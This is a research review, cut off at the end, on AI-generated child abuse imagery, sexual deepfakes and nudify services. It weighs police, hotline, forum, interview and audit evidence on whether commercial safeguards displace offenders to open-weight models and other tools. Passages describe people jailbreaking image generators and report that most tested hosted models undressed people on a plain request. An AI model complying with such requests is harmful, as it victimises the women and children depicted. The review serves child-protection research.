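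NCMEC's annual report combines three of these groups and describes the total, more than 182,000 reports, as involving people "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI CSAM. But about 80% of the total concerns people who put an existing abuse file into an AI tool. Those reports include no text prompts, so it's often hard to know whether the person wanted a new image. Only about 4% of the total concerns users who had generated or possessed AI CSAM, and some of them may have got it from someone else.

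The mix probably also reflects what companies can detect. Hash matching cannot recognise a newly generated image, as Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) explains. A person who uploads a well-known abuse image is therefore much easier to catch than one who uploads an ordinary photograph of a child.

In an earlier announcement, *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call* (2025), NCMEC said that AI-related reports had risen from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. Its later figure for all of 2025, excluding Amazon's reports, was only a little over 400,000. At least some of the spike must therefore have come from Amazon checking its training data, and probably most of it did.

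OpenAI's figures need similar care. According to TechStory, the company made 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, a 79-fold rise. But the pieces of content in those reports rose only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559, because the average report covered about one piece in 2025, down from more than three in 2024. OpenAI made still more reports in early 2026. Its products had many more users by then, and *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* notes that a rise can also come from changes in a company's automated moderation or its criteria for reporting.

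A report that someone tried to generate CSAM often means that a safeguard worked, because the company noticed the attempt and may have blocked it. A company with no detection would have nothing to report, so more reports don't show that commercial safeguards are getting weaker.

The reports show that many people misuse hosted AI tools despite the risk that deters the forum members. In 2025, there were tens of thousands of reports of users uploading files and writing prompts to try to generate CSAM. Even if each person accounted for several reports, a lot of people either didn't know about the monitoring or didn't care, so for them the provider's checks matter more than deterrence.

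### When a report reaches the police

A report threatens an offender only if it helps police find him. NCMEC lists companies that made at least 100 reports in 2025, more than half of which lacked enough information to locate the offence. The list includes Amazon's AI services, xAI, the chatbot company Character Technologies and the image-generation company Invoke AI. NCMEC says reports from Amazon and xAI improved significantly in early 2026.

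So the forum members who avoided Grok may have overestimated their risk of arrest in 2025. The deterrent is still real because people act on the risk they believe they face, but it could weaken if offenders learned that a company's reports rarely led to action. A provider can also improve its reports on its own, whatever happens to open-weight models.

Companies are poor at labelling AI images. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos in CyberTipline reports as AI-generated, while the companies had flagged only about 11,000 files that way. Without the label, investigators may spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist, or may dismiss a photograph of real abuse as fake.

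Many cases involve real children. NCMEC counts more than 275 identified victims of AI CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and says that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. Because the victim often knows them, these offenders may be easier for police to find than anonymous forum members with collections of custom models.

The largest police operation in these records concerned distribution. In February 2025, Europol supported authorities from 19 countries in Operation Cumberland, which identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests. The Internet Watch Foundation describes them as part of an international group that distributed CSAM made entirely with AI. Europol said the lack of national laws on such material had made the investigation exceptionally difficult. The operation shows that people who share AI CSAM can be caught, but it provides much less evidence about the risk to someone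 who makes images at home and doesn't share them.

### What prosecutions reveal about tools

Court cases may not reveal which generator an offender used, even though police can examine the suspect's computer. British prosecutors usually don't have to prove which tool made an image, because AI CSAM is illegal however it is made. Newer offences aimed at the generators themselves should give investigators more reason to identify them.

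One British case from 2024 does identify the tool. Hugh Nelson used a 3D graphics program with an AI function to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images. He sold some of the images online and gave others away. Greater Manchester Police called the case a landmark.

Nelson's customers didn't need a generator, because they could pay someone with the necessary skills. The IWF says a market for such skills still exists, even though the tools have become easier to use. A commercial provider's refusal may therefore send a user to another person rather than to other software. One case cannot show how common this is, and the program Nelson used, which has legitimate uses in 3D graphics, is hard to classify with the open-weight models and nudify services that dominate the debate.

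How an image was made may matter more in American courts. A US district court ruled in 2025 that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI CSAM, but not its production. If other courts agree, prosecutors will have more reason to prove that a defendant made an image himself, and their cases may reveal more about the tools.

For now, investigators' accounts are more informative than convictions. Experts and law enforcement officials told NBC News that offenders exploit loopholes in AI systems, open-source models and ready-made platforms. These accounts confirm that offenders use all of these routes, but don't show how often they use each one or whether they tried a commercial generator first.

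### Hosted generators and other crimes

Security companies have also reported AI tools that run on the dark web and require neither a powerful computer nor technical skill. If they worked well, they would combine the convenience of a nudify service with some of the anonymity of a private model, but there is little evidence that they do.

Resecurity (2025), a security company, described one such tool that anyone could use through the Tor browser without an account. The company said the tool could help people produce CSAM, and said it had worked with police to preserve evidence of this. But it gave no count of users or images, and most of the tests it described involved text or code. Some tasks took three to five minutes, which Resecurity took as a sign of limited computing power. Security companies also have a commercial interest in making new criminal tools sound important.

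The tool's operator claimed that it ran on an OpenAI model. If so, the tool bypassed OpenAI's safeguards but still depended on OpenAI, which might be able to cut it off. But Resecurity didn't establish whether the claim was true, and people who advertise on criminal marketplaces have reason to exaggerate.

The IWF has better evidence of hosted services on the ordinary web. In two months of 2025 it acted on 17 reports of AI CSAM on a single chatbot website, where the images appeared only to visitors who arrived by a particular route. The IWF had no legal power to test whether the chatbots had generated the images. Its analysts also found companion sites that could generate criminal images alongside sexual chats with simulated children, and members of the public had reached some of these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. In *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the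 IWF adds that some subscription services let customers choose from several models of children. Clicking on an advertisement takes far less determination than joining a dark-web forum, so these services could attract the casual users whom friction is meant to stop.

None of these police and hotline records documents the same routes for forged documents or extremist propaganda. The IWF and NCMEC deal only with the exploitation of children, so their records wouldn't be expected to cover other crimes. Resecurity warned that dark-web tools could help fraudsters and extremists, but it based this mainly on its own tests rather than criminal cases. The evidence about sexual imagery shouldn't be extended to forgery or propaganda, particularly since a forger may need only one convincing document and has less use for a tool that makes unlimited pictures.

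### What the records cannot see

The IWF acknowledges that much AI CSAM is beyond its reach, because people keep models on their own computers and share files through encrypted networks. A survey of 11 countries by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol concluded that at least 1.2 million children had had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The IWF assessed 8,029 AI files in 2025. Although one figure counts children and the other counts files, the gap is so large that the hotline must be seeing only a small part of the problem.

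The IWF's and NCMEC's figures exclude non-consensual imagery of adults, which is a large part of what nudify services produce. The records are therefore most informative about CSAM offenders, whose behaviour may be a poor guide to how a teenager would use a nudify app.

The biggest gap in these records concerns displacement. Someone who gives up after a refusal leaves at most one recorded attempt, and so does someone who switches to an open-weight model and never shares the results. Police who follow up a provider's report could sometimes tell the two apart by checking whether the suspect's computer also held an open model and when he installed it. Researchers would learn more about displacement from even a few hundred such cases than from another year's total of reports.

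## Counts of modified models and audits of the services that run them

Hotlines and police usually find an image first and may never learn what made it. Researchers can also start with the tools. Model-sharing sites publish how often people download each model, nudify services advertise their features and prices, and anyone can try a public app. This evidence is much better than police records at showing how easily someone can find an alternative to a commercial generator, but worse at showing how many people use the alternatives and what they make with them.

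### Models of real people

The best-known count comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which used public data on every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". Almost all of these models were for making realistic pictures of a particular person. At the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, about four in five of which were adapters, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times.

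Both totals cover Civitai alone. For a second, smaller count, Hawkins and colleagues searched both Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux (Black Forest Labs' model family) in their names. They dropped models that few people used and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. About 2,080 were made to imitate real people, with roughly 1,880 on Civitai and about 200 on Hugging Face. Of these 2,080 models, 96% imitated women.

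Some of the people described as celebrities are not widely known. More than 1,000 of the tagged models also had an Instagram tag, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers. But a model of somebody's classmate is unlikely to be on a public site, since few strangers would want it.

It's hard to say how many of the models were for sexual images. Civitai's rules at the time prohibited sexual depictions of real people but didn't clearly prohibit models that could make them. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw". In the hand-labelled sample, about 12% of the models of real people had names that suggested sexual use, usually because the subject worked in adult films. These percentages measure how uploaders described their models, and uploaders had good reason to be discreet. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images,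 so they couldn't check what an innocently described model would produce.

Download counts also don't measure how many images were made, since one person might download ten models and never run them while another makes thousands of pictures with one. The average "Celebrity" model had about 430 downloads, but the 100 most popular, 0.3% of these models, accounted for nearly 10% of all downloads. The 14.9 million downloads therefore can't be converted into a number of users or victims, but they do show that more than a few specialists wanted such models.

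Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of the new Flux adapters in the researchers' Civitai sample imitated real people. Some uploaders probably just remade their old Stable Diffusion models with better software. Even so, the jump suggests that releasing another open model has an effect even when Stable Diffusion is already available.

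A small group of accounts uploaded many of the models. About 2,800 accounts had uploaded at least one model. Half of them had uploaded exactly one, while a single account had uploaded 975. Uploaders earned very little on the site, where tips for all the "Celebrity" models totaled about $1,500. A host could slow the supply of new models by banning its most prolific uploaders.

Civitai did better when it had a clear rule. It prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make them. The site had also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AI CSAM. A search of public names and descriptions would miss a disguised model, but the contrast with the thousands of openly labelled models of adult women is still striking. (Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after which users re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging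 Face.)

### The models behind sexual video

Kamachee and colleagues tried to find out which open-weight models people use for sexual video. They began with ten model families with more than 10,000 downloads each on Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. They searched for each family's name in three ordinary Reddit communities and three sexual ones, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models to evade moderation. They calculated each family's share of the search results separately for sexual and other material.

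Two families, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for 86% of the results in the sexual Reddit communities and 40% in the ordinary ones. Wan alone accounted for 62% of the sexual results and 41% of the others among the models on Civitai and the archive, and for 94% and 91%, respectively, among finished videos on Civitai.

The 94% figure mainly shows that Civitai's users liked Wan, which was almost as dominant among nonsexual videos. The gap on Reddit is better evidence that people making sexual videos preferred particular models. For less popular models, the measures sometimes contradict each other. One family's share of sexual models on Civitai and the archive was more than twice its share of other models, yet it barely appeared in the sexual Reddit communities. A few families clearly dominate, but it's less clear which of them are used for sexual content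 more than their general popularity would predict.

A search result shows only that a post mentions a model, and a short model name can match unrelated posts. The researchers did not search for NCII because doing so would have been legally and ethically risky. They used sexual content in general as a stand-in, and much of it may be lawful. The shares add up to 100% across ten open models, so they leave out commercial generators. When the team ran the same Reddit search for xAI's Grok Imagine, which allowed some sexual video, it accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussions. Commercial services therefore already played some part in this activity in November 2025, before the worst misuse of Grok.

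If a few developers supply most of the base models, their decisions matter a lot, but they disclose little about those decisions. Alibaba reported filtering inappropriate material from Wan's training data but gave no details and didn't answer the researchers' questions. None of the ten developers' technical reports mentioned testing what the model could do after someone fine-tuned it for sexual content. Without such tests, nobody outside Alibaba can tell whether its filter was weak or users trained the missing abilities back in.

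In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues also searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that people often use to signal NCII or CSAM, and found more than 29,000 models. The researchers acknowledge that this is a poor estimate of the number of abusive models, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "realistic".

### Paying someone else to do it

Someone who can't find or make the right model can pay for it. Civitai's Bounties feature let users describe what they wanted and offer a reward. For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% were for adapters and 30% for finished images. Requesters had given someone the reward in 84% of cases.

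About 48% of the requests were for material that was not safe for work, and the weekly share passed half in September 2024. This category is much broader than NCII or even pornography. Ghosh and colleagues mostly relied on Civitai's ratings of the example images, which counted partial nudity or graphic violence as not safe for work. Only 323 requests were for depictions of real people, and the researchers classed 24 of those as explicit. Women were the target in 289 of the 323, and most of the people targeted were actors.

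The count of 24 is probably too low. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help sort the requests, but its safeguards, though working as intended, hindered this research on abuse by blocking the most explicit images. For requests with such images, the model received only the title and description, so it could have missed a request that identified a real woman only through her photograph.

The other 299 requests for real people may not have been harmless. They counted as safe for work because of how requesters presented them, but many wanted a reusable model. Once someone has a model that imitates a particular woman, the original request doesn't limit what they make with it.

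The average reward was $6.00 for an explicit request and $5.30 for any other. Some requesters paid extra outside the system, so the true prices were higher. Even so, the prices suggest that a lack of skill is a fairly weak barrier for someone willing to spend a few dollars and ask in public. Civitai's rules were also a weak barrier. Requests for real people continued after the site banned them in August 2024, and the consent notice it was meant to display on such requests was missing from 10 of the 24 explicit ones.

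The busiest fifth of requesters posted about 56% of the requests for real people, so requests were unevenly distributed, but a tiny, determined minority did not make nearly all of them. The most determined users may be missing from these figures, however, because someone who wants hundreds of images has a strong incentive to learn to make them rather than request them.

Ordinary freelance sites have a similar trade. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of AI-generated sexual content on Fiverr, 82.8% of which advertised features that could produce deepfakes. Three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025, and over half aimed their services at people who wanted material for OnlyFans. Some buyers may therefore have wanted an invented character or a sexualised version of themselves. The offers are good evidence of a growing supply, but they don't show how many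 victims there were.

### The nudify market

A person with one photograph and no interest in software will probably go to a nudify service instead. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 of these websites in July 2024 as a new customer would, noting what each offered and asked for. They found the sites through campaign groups and search results. They uploaded no photographs because they thought giving anyone's picture to the operators was unethical. The study therefore describes what the sites advertised, which may be better than what they delivered.

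Nineteen of the 20 nudify websites specialised in undressing women. Eighteen advertised automatic undressing, and nine could depict the person in a sexual act. Five sold their highest-paying customers a programming interface that could be used to build other nudify services. Because several websites can run on the same tool, the number of websites is a poor guide to the number of independent tools.

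The sites had hardly any safeguards, and those were mostly text. Half stated that the user needed the consent of the person pictured, but only seven did so outside the terms of service. Seven required the person pictured to be an adult, but only in the terms of service. Six never asked the user's age. Four let users start making images without an account, so the operator would have had little to identify them by.

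*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies online harms, shows little improvement since then. It covers 181 websites, of which 163 were accessible from Britain in April 2026. Two of those 163 verified that users were adults, 61 asked users to click a button saying they were, and 100 did neither.

ISD found that a typical site gives a new user one to five free images, then charges 10 to 50 cents per attempt or $10 to $20 for a monthly subscription. Someone whom a commercial generator has refused can therefore often use one of these sites for free. This matters more to the argument about friction than the number of sites does, because a person needs only one that works.

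The operators accept both cards and cryptocurrency. ISD's automated scan found traces of Stripe, Square or PayPal on dozens of the sites, but didn't check whether they worked as payment options. ISD then followed the payment process by hand on 28 sites and found that some card payments went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for card companies to identify the merchant. It found no evidence that the mainstream payment companies knew what the payments were for. Ding and colleagues note that 47 American attorneys general wrote to payment companies about the trade in 2025. ISD's findings suggest that some operators have already prepared for losing ordinary card processing.

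Sites also pay people to find customers. In an article for USENIX, the computing association that published their study, Gibson and colleagues report commissions of up to 50%. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that most of the ten most active promoters in its Reddit data shared referral links for more than one app. If a site closes, promoters like these can send their audience to another the same day.

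#### Visitors and income

ISD's 181 sites together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. This is the most recent broad estimate, but it probably counts someone who visits three sites three times. More importantly, ISD included face-swapping tools, video generators and general image editors that lacked safeguards against undressing people, so many of the visitors may have wanted something innocent.

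Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, counts visits more narrowly. Its *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports just over 10 million visits to ten leading nudify sites in October 2025, up 4% in six months. ISD's ten most popular sites had 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. The market can hardly have grown fivefold in a few weeks, so most of the gap probably comes from ISD's broader definition. Dedicated nudify sites therefore seem to get at least 10 million visits a month, and the wider group of sites that can do the same thing seems to get several times as many. Neither count includes bots inside messaging apps.

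The same problem affects comparisons over time. ISD cites a 2023 investigation by Graphika, a network-analysis company, which found that 34 providers had 24 million unique visitors in a month. ISD's total is two-thirds higher, but it covers more than five times as many sites and more kinds of tool. The market may well have grown since 2023, but these two totals don't show by how much.

Just over half the visits to ISD's top ten sites were direct, meaning that the visitor typed the address, used a bookmark or arrived in a way the tracking software couldn't identify. Another quarter came from unpaid search results and 3.6% from social media, where YouTube was the largest source. The traffic data can't show how many of these visitors came after another service refused their request.

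The best available figure for income comes from Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (July 2025). Indicator examined 85 sites by hand, combined the results with data from outside services, and estimated that the business might be worth up to $36 million a year. At $10 a purchase, that would be 3.6 million purchases. Actual revenue could be lower because the estimate is an upper figure, but the estimate could still understate the amount of abuse because it leaves out free images. The sites depended on mainstream infrastructure companies, including Amazon and Cloudflare.

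### What people asked for on Hugging Face

Hugging Face mostly hosts files for people to download, but it also runs models on its own computers. Developers can wrap a model in a small app called a Space, which visitors can use for free in a web browser without a powerful machine or technical knowledge. Somebody could also check the requests and images, as a commercial provider does.

For *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European watchdog AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task in June 2026. They had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of nearly 500 Spaces had code to check the finished output, and none had code to check the user's text or uploaded picture. The language model may have made mistakes, though a few errors wouldn't change the overall picture much. This method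 would also miss any safeguard inside a model's weights.

Missing checks matter less if the model can't make the prohibited image, so Bouchaud and Semenzin gave nine models that powered leading image-editing Spaces the same plain request to undress a person in an AI-generated picture. They used no jailbreak, and seven of the nine models complied. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes this as a test of nine tools, but the report presents it as a test of the models behind them. One request to each of nine models can't give a failure rate for Hugging Face as a whole. It does show that users of the most prominent models often wouldn't need any skill in getting around safeguards, because the trained-in refusal was missing or too weak to stop a simple request.

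#### The decoy

To learn what people ask such apps to do, the researchers then put up their own image-editing Spaces, which looked like ordinary tools and did not mention nudity. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. In one week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified these, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

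Some of the report's percentages are shares of all requests, and others are shares of sexual requests only. The counts below are approximate because they come from these rounded percentages.

| Type of request | Share as reported | Share of all requests | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 73% | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising a person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 61% | 655 |
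| Sexual request targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 4.9% | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all requests | 3.6% | 39 |

Women were the targets in 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Roughly one request in twenty would have produced CSAM if the app had worked. The number of requests is small, and the classifier may have misjudged some ages, but the researchers received them in a week through apps they hadn't advertised.

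The share of recognisable people is very different from what Hawkins and Ghosh found on Civitai, where most of the targets were famous. The tools may explain the difference. Somebody has to make a model of a person before others can download it, and a celebrity has enough fans to make that worthwhile. An image editor needs only one picture the user already has, so it works equally well on a neighbour. However, Bouchaud and Semenzin couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people, and some users may have uploaded AI-generated ones.

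The 73% is doubtful as a lower bound for what such Spaces process, though the researchers call it one because they didn't market theirs as sexual. People with an ordinary photo to edit have plenty of well-known apps, so an obscure new Space may attract an unusual number of people looking for a tool that won't refuse. The error message could also have inflated the figure by leading users to reword their requests and try again, since the researchers removed only duplicates.

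The experiment also does not show how many people sent the 1,081 submissions, or how many of them had tried a commercial generator first. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so a few visitors could have sent a large part of the total.

#### Hugging Face's reply

Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content made without consent and any sexual content involving minors. France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). US Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to the company's chief executive on 30 July, asking how Hugging Face reviewed Spaces before they became public, how many it had found that could make NCII, and how many it had removed (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).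 She set a deadline of 20 August.

Hassan's letter also cites Hugging Face's response to WIRED. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. But it said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible, and Hassan asked whether it had tried to do so.

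The company may be right about scanning everything, because developers build Spaces in many different ways, but it could test the apps instead of watching every user. On 5 August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically checks whether a Space can produce NCII, and said it had found Spaces on Hugging Face that could. This shows that such testing is feasible, but not how many harmful apps it would miss or how many harmless ones it would flag. If a Space failed the test, Hugging Face could require a filter on it or stop running it.

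That would close off a free and very easy option, which is probably worth doing for the sake of casual users.

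## What forum studies and interviews show about makers and their tools

Researchers can examine images on public forums where people post and request sexual fakes, and can sometimes work out which model made them. In interviews and surveys, makers describe how they chose a tool and what they did when it blocked a request.

### Which models made the images

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask each other for sexual fakes of real people. They collected 41 days of threads (27 January to 8 March 2026), containing 80,366 posts and 49,874 images and videos. Many of the images were ordinary photographs posted with requests, so the researchers used classifiers to pick out the fakes.

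The first classifier discarded images that weren't sexual. A commercial detector from the company Hive AI then flagged 13,539 of the rest as AI-generated. Such detectors often miss photographs in which AI has replaced only the clothing, because most of the picture is genuine, so the researchers trained another classifier to catch these. It found 2,363 more. They also checked 200 of the 8,203 videos by hand, found that over 98% of the sample was AI-generated sexual content, and counted all 8,203. The images and videos totaled 24,105.

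That total is approximate. The classifier for partly edited photographs was trained on only 164 images and got its perfect score on a test of 42 others, so it may have been less accurate on the rest of the board. The researchers also counted every AI-generated sexual image as a fake of a real person, so the total may include some pictures of invented people.

Hive's detector also ranks the models most likely to have made an image. Cui and colleagues attributed each fully generated image to the top-ranked model, and each video to the model ranked first most often across five sampled frames. On this basis, the Stable Diffusion family made about 42% of the images and Flux made 15%. Alibaba's Wan made 66.5% of the videos, and Hunyuan, another open-weight video model, made 7.3%. Open models therefore account for at least 57% of the attributed images and 73% of the videos. The remainder can't be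 read as the commercial generators' share, because there are many other open models. Cui and colleagues saw only a few instances of jailbroken general-purpose services in the threads.

Identifying the model behind an image is harder than recognising that AI made it, especially after someone has fine-tuned the model. Choosing the top-ranked model also gives an answer even when its score is barely higher than the next one's. The models shared on the board provide a rough check. Of 4,216 fine-tuned models that users linked to, 35.9% were based on SDXL, a member of the Stable Diffusion family, and 29.5% on Flux. Flux's share is about twice its share among the images, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but both measures suggest that these two families were the main ones.

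Correctly identifying the model that made an image doesn't show who ran it. A nudify service and a person with a home computer can both use Stable Diffusion, and a detector may not be able to tell their images apart. In both cases the user avoided a commercial provider's safeguards, but authorities can do more about a website than about a private computer.

Cui and colleagues did not attribute the 2,363 partly edited photographs to any generator because the detector couldn't handle them reliably. If none of these came from Stable Diffusion, its share of all the images would fall to about 36%, so the omission didn't create its lead. But nudify services specialise in such pictures, and some commercial image editors can make them when their safeguards fail. Ready-made services therefore probably matter most for this kind of image, and the study is least informative about it.

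*It Takes a Forum* gives commercial tools a larger role. It analysed 282,154 posts from a different 4chan board, along with posts and comments from six Reddit communities, between June and November 2025. On the 4chan board, xAI's Grok had 1,295 mentions, or 12.9% of all mentions of models, and Stable Diffusion had 11.7%. The study takes this as a sign that jailbroken general-purpose models are a significant part of the activity. However, a mention may be a question or a complaint. People also tend to call a modified model by its own name, and one nudification model had 1,049 mentions, nearly as many as Stable Diffusion. Grok probably mattered less than the raw comparison suggests, but it was mentioned too often to dismiss.

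Users of that board mostly wanted tools they could control. About three-quarters of their requests for resources were for tools to make images independently, such as models and adapters. Nearly 90% of reactions to a shared adapter were positive, while 30% of reactions to links to commercial nudify products were negative.

### Who the images show

Cui and colleagues classified 55.8% of the 24,105 items as showing people who weren't celebrities (53.5% of images and 60.3% of videos). They counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on a single platform as a celebrity, and used a Google language model to recognise faces, with a second pass to check the first. This procedure was right for 88 of 100 images they had labelled themselves. If it was wrong 12% of the time and every error went the same way, the true share could be between about 44% and 68%, so the majority isn't certain. The requests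 are stronger evidence, because about 75% of them were for people who weren't celebrities, and errors of that size would still leave a clear majority.

Cui and colleagues contrast their 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier research and describe a shift towards ordinary people. But much of the earlier evidence came from a marketplace that allowed only celebrities as subjects, so the choice of site must explain a large part of the difference. The researchers also tend to treat people who aren't famous as people the requesters know. Some requesters do describe friends or acquaintances, but others may have found a stranger's photograph online.

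Makers used SDXL for 36.4% of the celebrity images but 18.2% of the others. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the supply of adapters for famous women. Among the sexual models that users shared, they found 864 adapters for particular people, nearly all of them female celebrities. Removing such adapters from model-sharing sites may therefore help the women they depict but do little for everyone else.

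Removal has limits even for celebrities. Almost all the sexual models that users shared were on a single archive, and 63% of the models there had been deleted at least once from the site that first hosted them. The researchers collected only links that still worked, so their data excludes models that disappeared for good, and the 63% is not the share of deletions that fail.

### Requesters and producers

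Most people who asked for images on these boards apparently couldn't or didn't want to make them themselves. They posted a photograph or a name and waited for someone with the skill and equipment to reply. Both 4chan studies counted these requests, with very different results.

| | Cui and colleagues | *It Takes a Forum* |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 41 days in early 2026 | 165 days in 2025 |
| Requests for images | 16,876 | 17,702 |
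| Requests answered | 22.6% | 0.4% |
| How the researchers recognised an answer | A fake of the same person in the same thread | A reply that shared an image or a resource |
| Whom people asked for | 12,615 requests for people who weren't celebrities, 4,261 for celebrities | 6,098 posts labelled as requests for celebrities, 190 for private individuals |

Part of the gap in answered requests comes from the choice of boards. Cui and colleagues chose one devoted to requests, whereas *It Takes a Forum* followed a recurring thread where people also shared models and technical help. The studies also identified answers differently. Cui and colleagues matched faces, and they think their figure is too low because matching fails when a face is unclear. But it could also be too high, since one fake could count as an answer to several requests for the same woman. *It Takes a Forum* relied on text and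 replies, so it would miss an image that somebody posted without replying to the request.

The same differences affect the figures on whose images people wanted. A text classifier can detect a famous name, but it can't identify a classmate from a photograph with "please" written underneath. Even so, celebrities were favoured by 32 to 1 on one board and outnumbered by 3 to 1 on another, which is a strong reason not to generalise from either.

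The division between requesters and producers weakens the friction argument, because people without skills can rely on somebody who has them. The most prolific named account in Cui and colleagues' data posted 780 items in 41 days, or about 19 a day. If each item had been for a different person who would otherwise have given up, this account would have cancelled the effect of friction on 780 people. The true number is surely smaller, because some items were probably unrequested or made for the same people, but even a tenth of that, 78 people, would be a lot for one account.

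However, even in the community with the higher response rate, more than three-quarters of requests to producers got no recognised answer. If each attempt had an independent 22.6% chance of success, someone who asked three times would have about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once, but they would have to post in public and wait each time. A nudify service is quicker and more reliable, so it's a little surprising that so many people ask on 4chan at all. Some may want better quality or a video, or may not want to pay.

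Stopping a few producers could achieve a great deal if the supply depends on them. Cui and colleagues identified 61 named accounts that had each posted at least five fakes. Together, these accounts posted 20.7% of the total, and the top ten alone posted about 13.5%. That is a high concentration, but anonymous users and less active accounts still posted nearly four-fifths of the fakes. Since 91% of posts on the board were anonymous, nobody can tell whether the rest came from a few dozen people or thousands.

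The named producers also seem to attract requests. The five busiest threads all belonged to them, and requests peaked when the most prolific producer opened a new one. Some people may have saved their requests until he appeared, but if free, visible help leads others to ask for images they wouldn't otherwise have sought, producers also add to demand. Some of them advertised private commissions, so the free images may have served as samples.

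Producers can also be replaced. Of the 61, 17 gave other users technical advice. *It Takes a Forum* tracked 71 named users who began posting generated images after taking part in other ways, and 40 of them had earlier been in contact with people who taught or shared resources. The study suggests disrupting these teachers, who wrote only 1.3% of posts. This may be a good idea, but the 40 cases don't show that teaching led users to start posting images. Active users talk to more people of every kind, and the study gives no comparable figure for users who never began making images.

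*It Takes a Forum* found a different mix of people on Reddit and far more promotion of nudify services. Of the 1,543 users who mentioned at least one service, two-thirds posted a referral link. Mentions of the most discussed service fell sharply after October 2025, when it changed its terms so that it could cancel rewards and remove users' credits. Many people were probably advertising it for the credits, which suggests that an operator, or anyone able to pressure one, could reduce this kind of recruitment quite quickly.

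### What makers say about filters

Researchers can rarely tell from forum posts what somebody tried first. For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI, most of it lawful. They recruited most of them from an online community that prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but three interviewees disclosed that they had made it.

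Of the 22 people who made images or other visual content, 16 had assembled their own systems, often from open models and adapters, and seven had used ready-made applications. Most people who wrote erotica or role-played with chatbots instead used existing services. Many of them jailbroke commercial models even when they could have run an open one, so they weren't opposed to commercial systems in principle. Perhaps open image models met users' needs better than open text models did, or perhaps commercial image generators were harder to jailbreak. If the latter is true, commercial safeguards do keep image makers out, but they then turn to other tools.

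One participant, who had been using ChatGPT for stories and poetry, became "very annoyed" by its filters and went looking for communities devoted to sexual AI content. Overly strict filters can therefore lead people to outside tools they hadn't been seeking. This is only one case, though, and it involved lawful writing rather than an attempt to make a prohibited image.

Others enjoyed the challenge of getting past safeguards. One person who shared jailbreaks worked on whichever model people were having the most trouble with, and liked being admired for it. A stronger safeguard partly encourages someone like that to try to break it. Another person thought that years of jailbreaking had probably helped companies improve their security.

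Between them, the three who admitted making NCII had used most of the available methods. One had used a nudify app and had also fine-tuned a model to imitate a celebrity. Another had made an adapter for a paying client from a folder of photographs of someone he didn't know, and never asked what happened to it. The third, who tested AI safeguards professionally, had jailbroken an image generator to get past its refusals and make sexual images of public figures. He said he posted the images to warn people that the models were unsafe, but his posts contained little or no explanation.

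Their stated motives included boredom with pornography, curiosity, status and money. None said they wanted to hurt the person depicted, but people have reason not to admit that to an interviewer. One of the three later denied having made any such images.

Other participants turned this work down. One had built a tool for generating sexual images and said that customers' most common request was a feature for undressing a person in a photograph. He refused to add it and didn't let users upload photographs. Another had rejected several paid requests, including one for images of the customer's mother or sister. Mink and colleagues see social pressure within these communities as a possible way to reach skilled makers, because they expect removing nudify tools to affect less skilled people more. This seems sensible, although the participant who could fine-tune a model had also used a nudify app,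 so even skilled people sometimes use the easier tools.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. The participants were enthusiasts, some of whom spent hours a day on the hobby, so three out of 28 isn't a reliable estimate of how many makers of AI pornography also make NCII. The sample almost entirely lacks people who use an app to make a fake nude of one classmate and never join a community.

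### How young people find the tools

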